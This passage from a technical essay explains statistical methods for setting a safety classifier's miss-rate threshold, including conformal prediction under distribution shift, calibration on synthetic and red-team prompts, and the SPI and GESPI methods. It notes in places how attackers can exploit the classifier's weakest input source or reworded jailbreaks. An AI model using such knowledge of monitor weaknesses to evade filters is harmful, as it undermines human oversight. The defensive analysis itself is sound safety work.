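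In the chemical and cyber example, every weight differs from 1 by 0.8, so the divergence is 0.64. To guarantee a 5% miss rate at that radius, the developer has to calibrate at 0.34%, which takes at least 293 examples. With 200, the classifier would have to flag everything. The method is much stricter than calibrating at α/1.8 because the radius limits only an average. Within that radius, a group that makes up 0.34% of the calibration source could make up 5% of real harmful traffic, nearly 15 times as much, and the classifier might miss that entire group.

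A radius of 0.64 has no obvious meaning for text, because nobody can tell from a collection of jailbreaks whether real attacks are within 0.64 of it or within 6.4. The chi-squared divergence is infinite if real attackers can send even one prompt that the calibration source could never produce.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, use f-divergences to carry guarantees for drones from a simulator to the real world. They acknowledge that the radius is often not known exactly beforehand, and treat it as a setting for how cautious the system is. This is reasonable for designing a drone, but a developer who picks the radius this way has not established the classifier's miss rate.

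The Lévy–Prokhorov distance is easier to interpret. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to describe a shift with two radii, ε and ρ. Every example may move by up to ε, and a share ρ may then change in any way. For a classifier's scores, this means most real harmful inputs score at most ε lower than their curated counterparts, while a share ρ can have any score.

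The developer calibrates at α − ρ and then lowers the threshold by ε. For a 5% miss rate with ρ = 2%, ε = 0.1 and 199 examples, the initial threshold is the sixth-lowest score. If that score is 0.27, the corrected threshold is 0.17. The method can handle kinds of harm missing from the calibration source, provided they fit within ρ. But if ρ is as large as α, the classifier has to flag everything, so a 1% target requires ρ to be below 1%.

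For text, ε is better defined on the scores than on the prompts. Changing one word can turn a refusal into a success for the attacker, so a small distance between prompts doesn't guarantee a small distance between scores. A developer could reword each curated prompt many times and see how far its score falls. This gives some idea of ε for those kinds of rewording, but doesn't help estimate ρ.

Aolaritei and colleagues' experiments also show that the correction depends on knowing the shift. When they added noise to images and changed some labels themselves, they could set ρ to the share of changed labels and ε to twice the noise level, and coverage stayed above its 90% target. They didn't know the shift for photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, so they tried many pairs of ρ and ε and plotted which ones reached 90% coverage. Measuring that coverage requires labels for the new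 photographs.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, come closest to calibrating on synthetic examples with a safety margin. They simulated a vehicle that had to avoid two moving obstacles in a corridor, and used a generative model to produce calibration data for the current conditions. When the vehicle planned its whole route in advance, calibrating on synthetic data without a margin still led to safety violations. With a margin, the vehicle stayed almost perfectly safe in all ten test environments. But Rahaman and colleagues say the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge, and they estimated it using some data from the test conditions.

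### Using the lowest of several thresholds

A developer with several curated sources can calibrate on each one separately, with the same target miss rate, and use the lowest resulting threshold. This avoids having to guess either a mix or a radius.

The guarantee holds for any fixed mixture of the sources. Call the sources Q₁ to Q_J, their thresholds t₁ to t_J, and the lowest threshold t. Let F_j(t) be the share of inputs from source j that score below t, and let λ_j be that source's share of real harmful traffic. Because t is no higher than t_j, F_j(t) is at most F_j(t_j), and the ordinary rule keeps the average of F_j(t_j) at or below α. The true miss rate is

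λ₁F₁(t) + … + λ_J F_J(t).

This is a weighted average of quantities whose averages over calibration sets are each at most α, so its average is also at most α, and the developer doesn't need to know the λs for this to hold.

Suppose the thresholds for a 5% miss rate are 0.42 on red-team prompts, 0.61 on synthetic prompts and 0.35 on collected incidents. The classifier then flags everything that scores at least 0.35, the lowest of the three. The expected miss rate is at most 5% for any mixture of these three kinds of input, even if all real harmful traffic resembles the incidents.

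A threshold of 0.35 flags every harmless input that scores between 0.35 and the threshold the developer would have chosen with better information. If 0.2% of harmless messages score at least 0.61 and 1.5% score at least 0.35, a million harmless messages produce 15,000 false alarms at the 0.35 threshold, compared with 2,000 at 0.61. The extra 13,000 are unnecessary if all real harmful inputs resemble the synthetic prompts.

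In other cases the rule gives the same threshold the developer would get by knowing the mix. For the chemical and cyber requests, the developer would calibrate on each set of 100 and get the fifth-lowest score in each. The fifth-lowest cyber score is the sixth-lowest overall, which is the threshold the weighted rule gave.

Each source needs at least 19 examples for a 5% target miss rate. With many small sources, the lowest threshold will often come from an unlucky sample. A source that contains harmless prompts labelled as harmful can also lower the threshold for all traffic, so the developer should read the lowest-scoring examples from the source that sets the threshold.

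If the developer knows only roughly that cyber requests make up, say, 60% to 95% of harmful traffic, they can apply the weighted rule at both ends of that range and use the lower threshold. Every mix in between is a weighted average of the mixes at the two ends, so the same proof covers it.

The guarantee on the average holds only if the mix of sources is fixed independently of the calibration sets. Attackers can break it if they discover which source the classifier handles worst at the chosen threshold and send only that kind of input. The developer can protect against this by requiring high confidence in each threshold instead. With three sources and 98.3% confidence in each, there is at least a 95% probability that all three true miss rates are below the target, and therefore that the miss rate for any mix the attackers choose is too.

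A mixture of curated sources still leaves out new kinds of attack. If nobody had thought to include attacks rewritten as stories, which often got past the Gemini probe, taking the lowest threshold would have given no assurance about them.

### Users who respond to the filter

Attackers may also find new wordings in response to what the classifier blocks. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes ordinary covariate shift, in which the new distribution is fixed in advance, from feedback covariate shift, in which it depends on the calibration data. Reweighting can work in both settings if the developer knows the new distribution. Barber and colleagues mention one application in which the statistician controls the distribution of new inputs, but a safety classifier's operator doesn't control what attackers send.

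In *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) instead list the ways people might alter their inputs, then prepare for the worst of them. For a safety classifier, the developer would produce many altered versions of each calibration example, keep those that are still harmful, and record the lowest score among these versions and the original. The developer would then set the threshold by applying the ordinary rule to these lowest scores.

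If the original examples are exchangeable with what users would have sent without the filter, then the lowest scores across each example's listed versions are exchangeable too, because the developer computes them all in the same way. A new input's lowest score therefore falls below the threshold with probability at most α. Any listed version the user sends scores at least as high, so the miss rate is also at most α. With 199 examples and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these lowest scores, which might be 0.12 when the tenth-lowest original score is 0.31.

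Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a spam filter whose predictions were meant to include the correct label 90% of the time. When simulated spammers altered their emails to avoid detection, ordinary conformal prediction included the correct label only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and the type of alteration. The strategic method included it 87% to 91% of the time.

The simulated spammers used the same kinds of alteration that the method accounted for. In tests on predicting which students would drop out, Csillag and colleagues also varied how much effort people put into misleading the model. The guarantee held when people put in less effort than the calibration assumed, but it generally failed when they put in more, unless the calibration already assumed so much effort that extra effort gained little.

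They also prove that if the list is wrong, coverage falls short by at most the total variation distance between the real alterations and the closest ones on the list, averaged over inputs. This bound is not much help for text, because two people who reword the same request will seldom produce the same sentence, so the distance will be close to 1.

The method corrects for users' responses but not for a poor choice of original examples. Synthetic prompts that omit a kind of harm will still omit it after twenty rewordings. If a red team attacked the current classifier, it has already reworded its final prompts, and rewording them again could lower the threshold more than necessary.

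### The assumption behind each correction

Each correction replaces exchangeability with an assumption that no developer can confirm using curated examples and unlabelled traffic alone. Some checks can still expose a bad assumption or show that it makes little difference:

| Correction | Assumption that replaces exchangeability | Possible check without real harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weights by category | The mix is right, and real and curated inputs in the same category score alike | Try other plausible mixes and see whether the threshold changes much |
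| Weights from unlabelled traffic | The same share of messages is harmful for every kind of input | A very small effective sample size is a warning, but a normal one proves nothing |
| Calibrating at α/Γ | No kind of harmful input is more than Γ times as common in real traffic as in the source | Large differences between curated sources suggest that Γ is too low |
| f-divergence radius | The real distribution lies within the chosen radius | As for Γ, although the radius is harder to relate to kinds of input |
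| Lévy–Prokhorov radii | At most a share ρ of real inputs are unlike the curated ones, and the rest score at most ε lower | Rewording prompts can show that ε is too small, but ρ remains a guess |
| Lowest of several thresholds | Real harmful traffic is a fixed mixture of the sources | Leave out each source in turn and see whether the others would have covered it |
| Strategic calibration | The original examples are exchangeable with users' original inputs, and the list contains every alteration users make | A new red team can find alterations missing from the list |

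## What can a few real harmful examples add?

Forty real harmful inputs are too few to set a reliable threshold alone, but they can limit the error in a threshold based on red-team or synthetic examples. Corrections that use no real examples depend on assumptions about real harmful traffic that a developer can't confirm. If 0.05% of messages are harmful, reviewers would need to label about 30,000 random messages to find 15 real cases, about 80,000 to find 40, and about 400,000 to find the 199 used in the earlier calculations.

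### Why pooling loses the guarantee

Adding 40 real cases to 1,000 synthetic ones and calibrating on the pooled set changes very little. In the earlier example of blatant and coded requests, a threshold missed 7.6% of real harmful requests and 3.4% of synthetic ones. Its miss rate on the pooled set would be about 3.6%.

Pooling also gives no guarantee. With 1,040 examples and a 5% target, the threshold is the 52nd-lowest score. If all 40 real cases score below every synthetic one, the threshold is the 12th-lowest synthetic score. The classifier then misses every real harmful input, although the nominal miss rate is 5%.

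In *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues (2025) developed a method (SPI) that uses both real and synthetic data and keeps a guarantee. They point out that simply mixing the two would break the guarantee.

### Windows of synthetic ranks

SPI uses the real cases to decide which synthetic scores a new input may be compared with. The version described here calibrates each class separately, so applying it to the harmful class alone controls the miss rate. The original method treats high scores as unusual. For a safety classifier, the unusual harmful inputs have low scores, so the order of the scores is reversed below.

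Suppose there are 15 real harmful examples, 1,000 synthetic ones and a target miss rate α of 5%. The new harmful input brings the number of real ones to 16.

1. *Windows.* If real and synthetic scores had the same distribution, the lowest of the 16 real scores would probably fall somewhere near the bottom of the synthetic ones. A counting formula gives the probability of each position. SPI cuts off a probability of β/2 at each end and keeps the positions in between as a window. With β = 0.4, the window for the lowest real score runs from about the 14th-lowest synthetic score to about the 96th. The window for the second-lowest real score starts just above the 50th, and the windows for higher ranks start higher still.
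2. *Mapping.* The new input's rank among the real cases determines its window. If its score lies inside the window, SPI rounds it up to the next synthetic score. If the score lies outside, SPI moves it to the nearer end of the window.
3. *Threshold.* The ordinary rule, applied to the synthetic scores, sets the threshold at the 50th-lowest. The classifier flags the new input if its mapped score is at least that high.

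If a new input scores above at least one of the 15 real cases, its window is entirely above the threshold, so the classifier flags it. If it scores below all 15, the classifier flags it only if it scores above the 49th-lowest synthetic score, because SPI then rounds its score up to the 50th. The procedure is therefore equivalent to a single threshold at the lowest real score or the 49th-lowest synthetic score, whichever is lower.

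Bashari and colleagues prove two theorems about the method. The first depends on how close the two sources are. Let d be the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions of the score at a given rank, averaged over the 16 ranks. The expected miss rate is then at most

α + β + d.

With β = 0.4, this limit is 45% even if the synthetic examples are perfect. The β term covers an extreme case in which every real score falls outside its window. In practice, the miss rate is usually much closer to α.

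The second theorem bounds the expected miss rate for any set of synthetic examples. The new input is equally likely to take any of the 16 ranks, and the classifier can miss it only at ranks whose window extends below the threshold. In this case only the lowest rank has such a window, so the expected miss rate is at most 1/16, or 6.25%. With the real examples alone, the ordinary rule would have to flag every input to meet a 5% target.

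A smaller β improves the first limit but weakens the second. At β = 0.05, the first limit is 10% for perfect synthetic examples, but the windows are so wide that the classifier could miss inputs at the three lowest ranks. The worst case is then 3/16, or 18.75%.

The worst-case theorem still holds if the developer chooses the synthetic examples after looking at the real ones, as long as the developer decides in advance how many to choose. A developer with twenty batches of red-team prompts could therefore use the five whose scores are most similar to those of the real examples.

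### A pooled threshold with two limits

Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, found a simpler construction that also works for hypothesis tests and other statistical procedures. Their method, GESPI, runs the ordinary calibration rule three times:

1. on the real cases at the target level α, which gives the threshold t_real(α);
2. on the real cases at a looser level α + ε, which gives t_real(α+ε);
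3. on the real and synthetic cases together at level α, which gives t_pool.

GESPI flags an input if it reaches the first threshold and at least one of the other two. An input reaches at least one of two thresholds if it reaches the lower one, and it reaches both if it reaches the higher one. The combined threshold is therefore

t = max{ t_real(α), min[ t_pool, t_real(α+ε) ] }.

Since t_real(α) is never above t_real(α+ε), the two real-data thresholds act as a lower and an upper limit. The classifier uses the pooled threshold if it lies between them, and otherwise uses the closer limit.

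The guarantee doesn't depend on the synthetic examples. The combined threshold is never above t_real(α+ε), so every input it misses would also be missed at t_real(α+ε), where the ordinary rule keeps the expected miss rate at or below α + ε.

With 40 real cases and α = ε = 5%, 5% of 41 rounds down to 2 and 10% of 41 rounds down to 4, so the threshold lies between the second-lowest and fourth-lowest real scores. The certified miss rate is 10% (more exactly 4/41, or 9.8%). If the four lowest real scores are 0.18, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.37, a pooled threshold of 0.31 stays at 0.31, one of 0.52 comes down to 0.37, and one of 0.11 goes up to 0.24.

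A developer who can accept a 10% miss rate could also calibrate on the 40 real cases alone, at 10%. Good synthetic examples bring the miss rate closer to 5% and make it depend less on which 40 cases the reviewers happened to find. The next table shows this for an unlimited supply of synthetic examples whose scores match real ones perfectly. It also includes a version of GESPI without the lower limit, which uses the lower of t_pool and t_real(α+ε).

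| Rule with 40 real cases | Average miss rate, perfect synthetic examples | Standard deviation | Highest possible average, any synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases alone at 5% | 4.9% | 3.3 points | 4.9% |
| Real cases alone at 10% | 9.8% | 4.6 points | 9.8% |
| GESPI with both limits | 6.1% | 2.5 points | 9.8% |
| GESPI with the upper limit only | 4.8% | 0.6 points | 9.8% |

The version with both limits has an average miss rate above 5% because the second-lowest real score is often too high by chance, and the lower limit then raises a pooled threshold that was already right. The lower limit protects against false alarms, since without it, synthetic examples that score far too low could pull the threshold down so far that the classifier flags most traffic. An operator who worries more about misses should probably leave out the lower limit.

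The certified 10% miss rate is an average over possible sets of 40 real cases. If the synthetic examples are so bad that the upper limit always applies, about one set in eight gives a threshold that misses more than 15% of real harmful inputs. To be 95% confident that a particular threshold misses less than 10%, the developer would have to lower the upper limit from the fourth-lowest real score to the lowest, and drop the lower limit.

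With 15 real cases, 5% of 16 is less than 1, so calibrating on real cases alone would require flagging everything. At 10%, the rule allows the lowest real score as a threshold. GESPI then uses the lower of the pooled threshold and the lowest real score, and the expected miss rate is at most 6.25%. The threshold is almost the same as SPI's, and the guarantee is identical.

### What ε buys

Bashari and colleagues call ε an "admission cost" for the chance to benefit from synthetic data. With 15 real cases and a 5% target, accepting this ε allows the classifier to let some traffic through. Any ε below 1.25 percentage points would not help, because 15 cases can't support a guarantee below 6.25%.

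It would be better to keep the guarantee at α and pay nothing, but *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* includes a proof that this is pointless. If a method keeps its error at or below α for every possible distribution of synthetic data, some method that uses only the real data does at least as well, apart from an arbitrarily small difference. The reason is easy to see. A guarantee that covers every synthetic set also covers one that the developer wrote down before collecting any data. With that set fixed, the method's output depends only on the real cases. (The result compares worst-case error rates and says nothing directly about false alarms.)

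The choice of ε depends on how much extra risk the operator can accept if the synthetic examples are poor. Bashari and colleagues suggest a fraction of α, such as a fifth or a half. For a 1% target with ε = 0.5%, a developer needs at least 66 real cases to avoid flagging everything, compared with 99 at ε = 0. So a few dozen real cases are too few for strict targets, no matter how many synthetic examples are added.

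They also suggest first testing whether the synthetic examples resemble the real ones, and using only the real cases if they clearly don't. With 40 real cases, this test has little power. If a threshold misses 5% of synthetic examples and 10% of real harmful inputs, a one-sided test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference only about 37% of the time. If the threshold missed 15% of real inputs, the test would detect the difference about 74% of the time. The guarantee at α + ε holds whether or not the test works, because the upper limit still applies.

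### Experiments on images and proteins

These papers do not test either method on a safety filter. The image classification experiments are the most relevant because they control the error separately for each class. The classifier gives each photograph a set of possible labels, and a miss occurs when the true label is not in the set. Larger sets correspond roughly to more false alarms.

In the SPI experiments, each of 30 classes had 15 real photographs and 1,000 images from the generator Stable Diffusion, with a target miss rate of 5%. Real photographs alone led to sets containing all 30 labels, the equivalent of flagging everything. Calibration on generated images alone gave miss rates between 0.7% and 99.4%. With SPI, they were between 0.6% and 6.4%, in line with the 6.25% limit after allowing for sampling error. These are five of the classes:

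| Class | Miss rate, generated images alone | Miss rate, SPI | Average labels per set, SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral (a butterfly) | 99.4% | 6.4% | 5.8 |
| Siberian husky | 43.3% | 5.9% | 4.2 |
| Beaver | 14.9% | 5.7% | 3.9 |
| Magpie | 6.4% | 4.3% | 3.1 |
| Barracouta (a fish) | 0.7% | 0.6% | 6.8 |

The classifier almost never recognised real photographs of the admiral, so its scores for them were very different from its scores for generated images. SPI still stayed close to the limit, because 15 real photographs were enough to reveal the difference.

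GESPI gave similar results on the same classes with images from another generator, FLUX, and ε = 2%. The pictures of huskies looked realistic, yet calibration on them alone missed about 40% of real huskies. A person who judged synthetic prompts by eye could also wrongly trust them. Relying on very few real cases is also risky. With calibration on 15 real magpies at the looser level of 7%, the miss rate reached 40% in some runs. With GESPI, it stayed close to 5% and varied much less.

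The protein experiment had only ten real cases. AlphaFold2 predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein, and the researchers wanted to withhold the parts of each prediction that were likely to be off by more than 3 ångströms. With α = ε = 5%, calibration on the ten real proteins alone withheld all of one test protein's predicted structure. After adding up to 1,000 related proteins with estimated errors, GESPI withheld 85.6% of it and released wrong predictions for about 7% of the protein. On a second protein, with the same calibration data, the share withheld fell further, from about 91% to 48%, and neither method released any errors.

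The GESPI experiments include outlier detection on credit-card fraud and network-attack data, a task superficially closer to safety filtering. The researchers measured the share of outliers that GESPI caught, but the guarantee there limits only false alarms on normal data, not missed outliers.

### Borrowing the gap from other categories

A developer may have real cases for some kinds of harm and none for others. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, propose a way to use tasks with real data to correct synthetic results for tasks without it. They measure the gap between the real and synthetic results on each past task that has both, then use the range of gaps to adjust the synthetic result for a new task.

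The guarantee requires the new task to be exchangeable with the past ones. The new task's gap is then equally likely to take any rank among the past gaps, by the same argument that justifies the conformal rule for single inputs. Each past task counts as one example, however much data it contains. If the tasks are only roughly exchangeable, the developer can give more weight to the past tasks most similar to the new one, and the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on total variation distance.

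Tan and Zrnic tested this on opinion surveys and on comparisons of AI models:

| Quantity estimated | Source of synthetic data | Target coverage | Coverage with past gaps | Coverage if synthetic data are treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans' average warmth towards social groups, 33 tasks | GPT-3.5 imitating respondents | 85% | 97% | 3% |
| Approval of the US president by region and date, 48 tasks | GPT-4o imitating respondents | 80% | 100% | 0% |
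| How often people prefer a model's answers, 73 models | A model trained to predict human votes | 90% | 100% | 19% |

The corrected intervals can be wide. For the warmth ratings, the median width was 29.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and an interval that wide would be useless for a miss rate. For the model comparisons, the median width was 6.7 percentage points. Predicted votes on the same pairs of answers were presumably a much better substitute for human votes than imitation respondents were for survey answers.

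For a safety classifier, a task could be a category of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. The gap is the miss rate on real cases minus the miss rate on synthetic ones, both at the same fixed threshold. Suppose that audits of nine categories found gaps of −2, 0, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 22 percentage points. In a tenth category without real cases, the classifier misses 4% of synthetic examples. The tenth gap exceeds all nine others with probability at most 1/10, so the developer can be 90% confident that the miss rate in that category is at most 4% + 22%, or 26%. (This treats the nine measured gaps as exact.)

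With only nine categories, the category with the largest gap determines the 90% upper limit. Using the second-largest gap would take 19 categories, and even then the limit could be high. For example, if a developer calibrated on the gaps of 29 of the 30 image classes in the SPI experiment, the 90% upper limit on the remaining class's miss rate would be 31.5% in most cases, although half of the classes had miss rates below 8%.

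Measuring the gaps also requires many real cases. With 15 in each of 19 categories, reviewers would have to find 285, more than the 199 in the earlier calculations. Even then, the estimate for each category would be imprecise, since finding no misses among 15 cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%. Tan and Zrnic account for this by replacing each measured gap with a confidence interval, which raises the final limit further.

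The assumption of exchangeability is probably a bigger obstacle. They call it a "substantive requirement" and acknowledge that suitable tasks may be hard to find. Harm categories don't usually lack real cases by chance. Requests about nuclear weapons are rare, the details are secret, and the people who send them try to hide what they want, whereas fraud and self-harm are common enough for reviewers to find many examples. Synthetic examples for nuclear weapons are also likely to be worse, because their writers have seen fewer real ones. A new category like this is therefore more likely to have the largest gap of all the categories than exchangeability allows. Successive jailbreak campaigns within one category might be better tasks, if attackers' methods don't change too much between campaigns.

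A developer who also has a few real cases in the new category can calculate one upper limit from those cases and another from the past gaps, each at 95% confidence, and use the lower one with 90% confidence. With excellent synthetic data, this limit could be much lower than one from the real cases alone, but unlike GESPI's guarantee, it is valid only if the tasks are exchangeable.

### Real cases that the filter found

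Both SPI and GESPI tolerate arbitrarily bad synthetic examples, but they require the real cases to be exchangeable with the harmful inputs in deployment. Bashari and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of SPI. A developer who takes 40 cases from an incident record therefore still has a source mismatch problem, now with the real cases instead of the synthetic examples.

Suppose all 40 examples come from the 80% of harmful inputs that an old filter catches. If GESPI's threshold misses 10% of inputs like those and 60% of the rest, the true miss rate is 20%, twice the certified rate.

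The lower limit does harm if the real cases come from the current classifier's own flags. Suppose the classifier flags everything that scores 0.5 or higher. Then no recorded case scores below 0.5, including the second-lowest of the 40. If new red-team prompts bring the pooled threshold down to 0.3, GESPI with both limits raises it back to at least 0.5 and discards the only evidence of low-scoring attacks. With the upper limit alone, the threshold would stay at 0.3. This is a good reason to drop the lower limit whenever the real cases come from a filter, although the resulting threshold still has no guarantee for real traffic.

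A random audit that includes unflagged conversations avoids this bias, unless the reviewers focus on suspicious scores and then give every harmful example they find the same weight. In the earlier audit by score, some misses represented 4 conversations and others 196. With only 40 cases, such unequal weights would probably force the weighted rule to flag everything.
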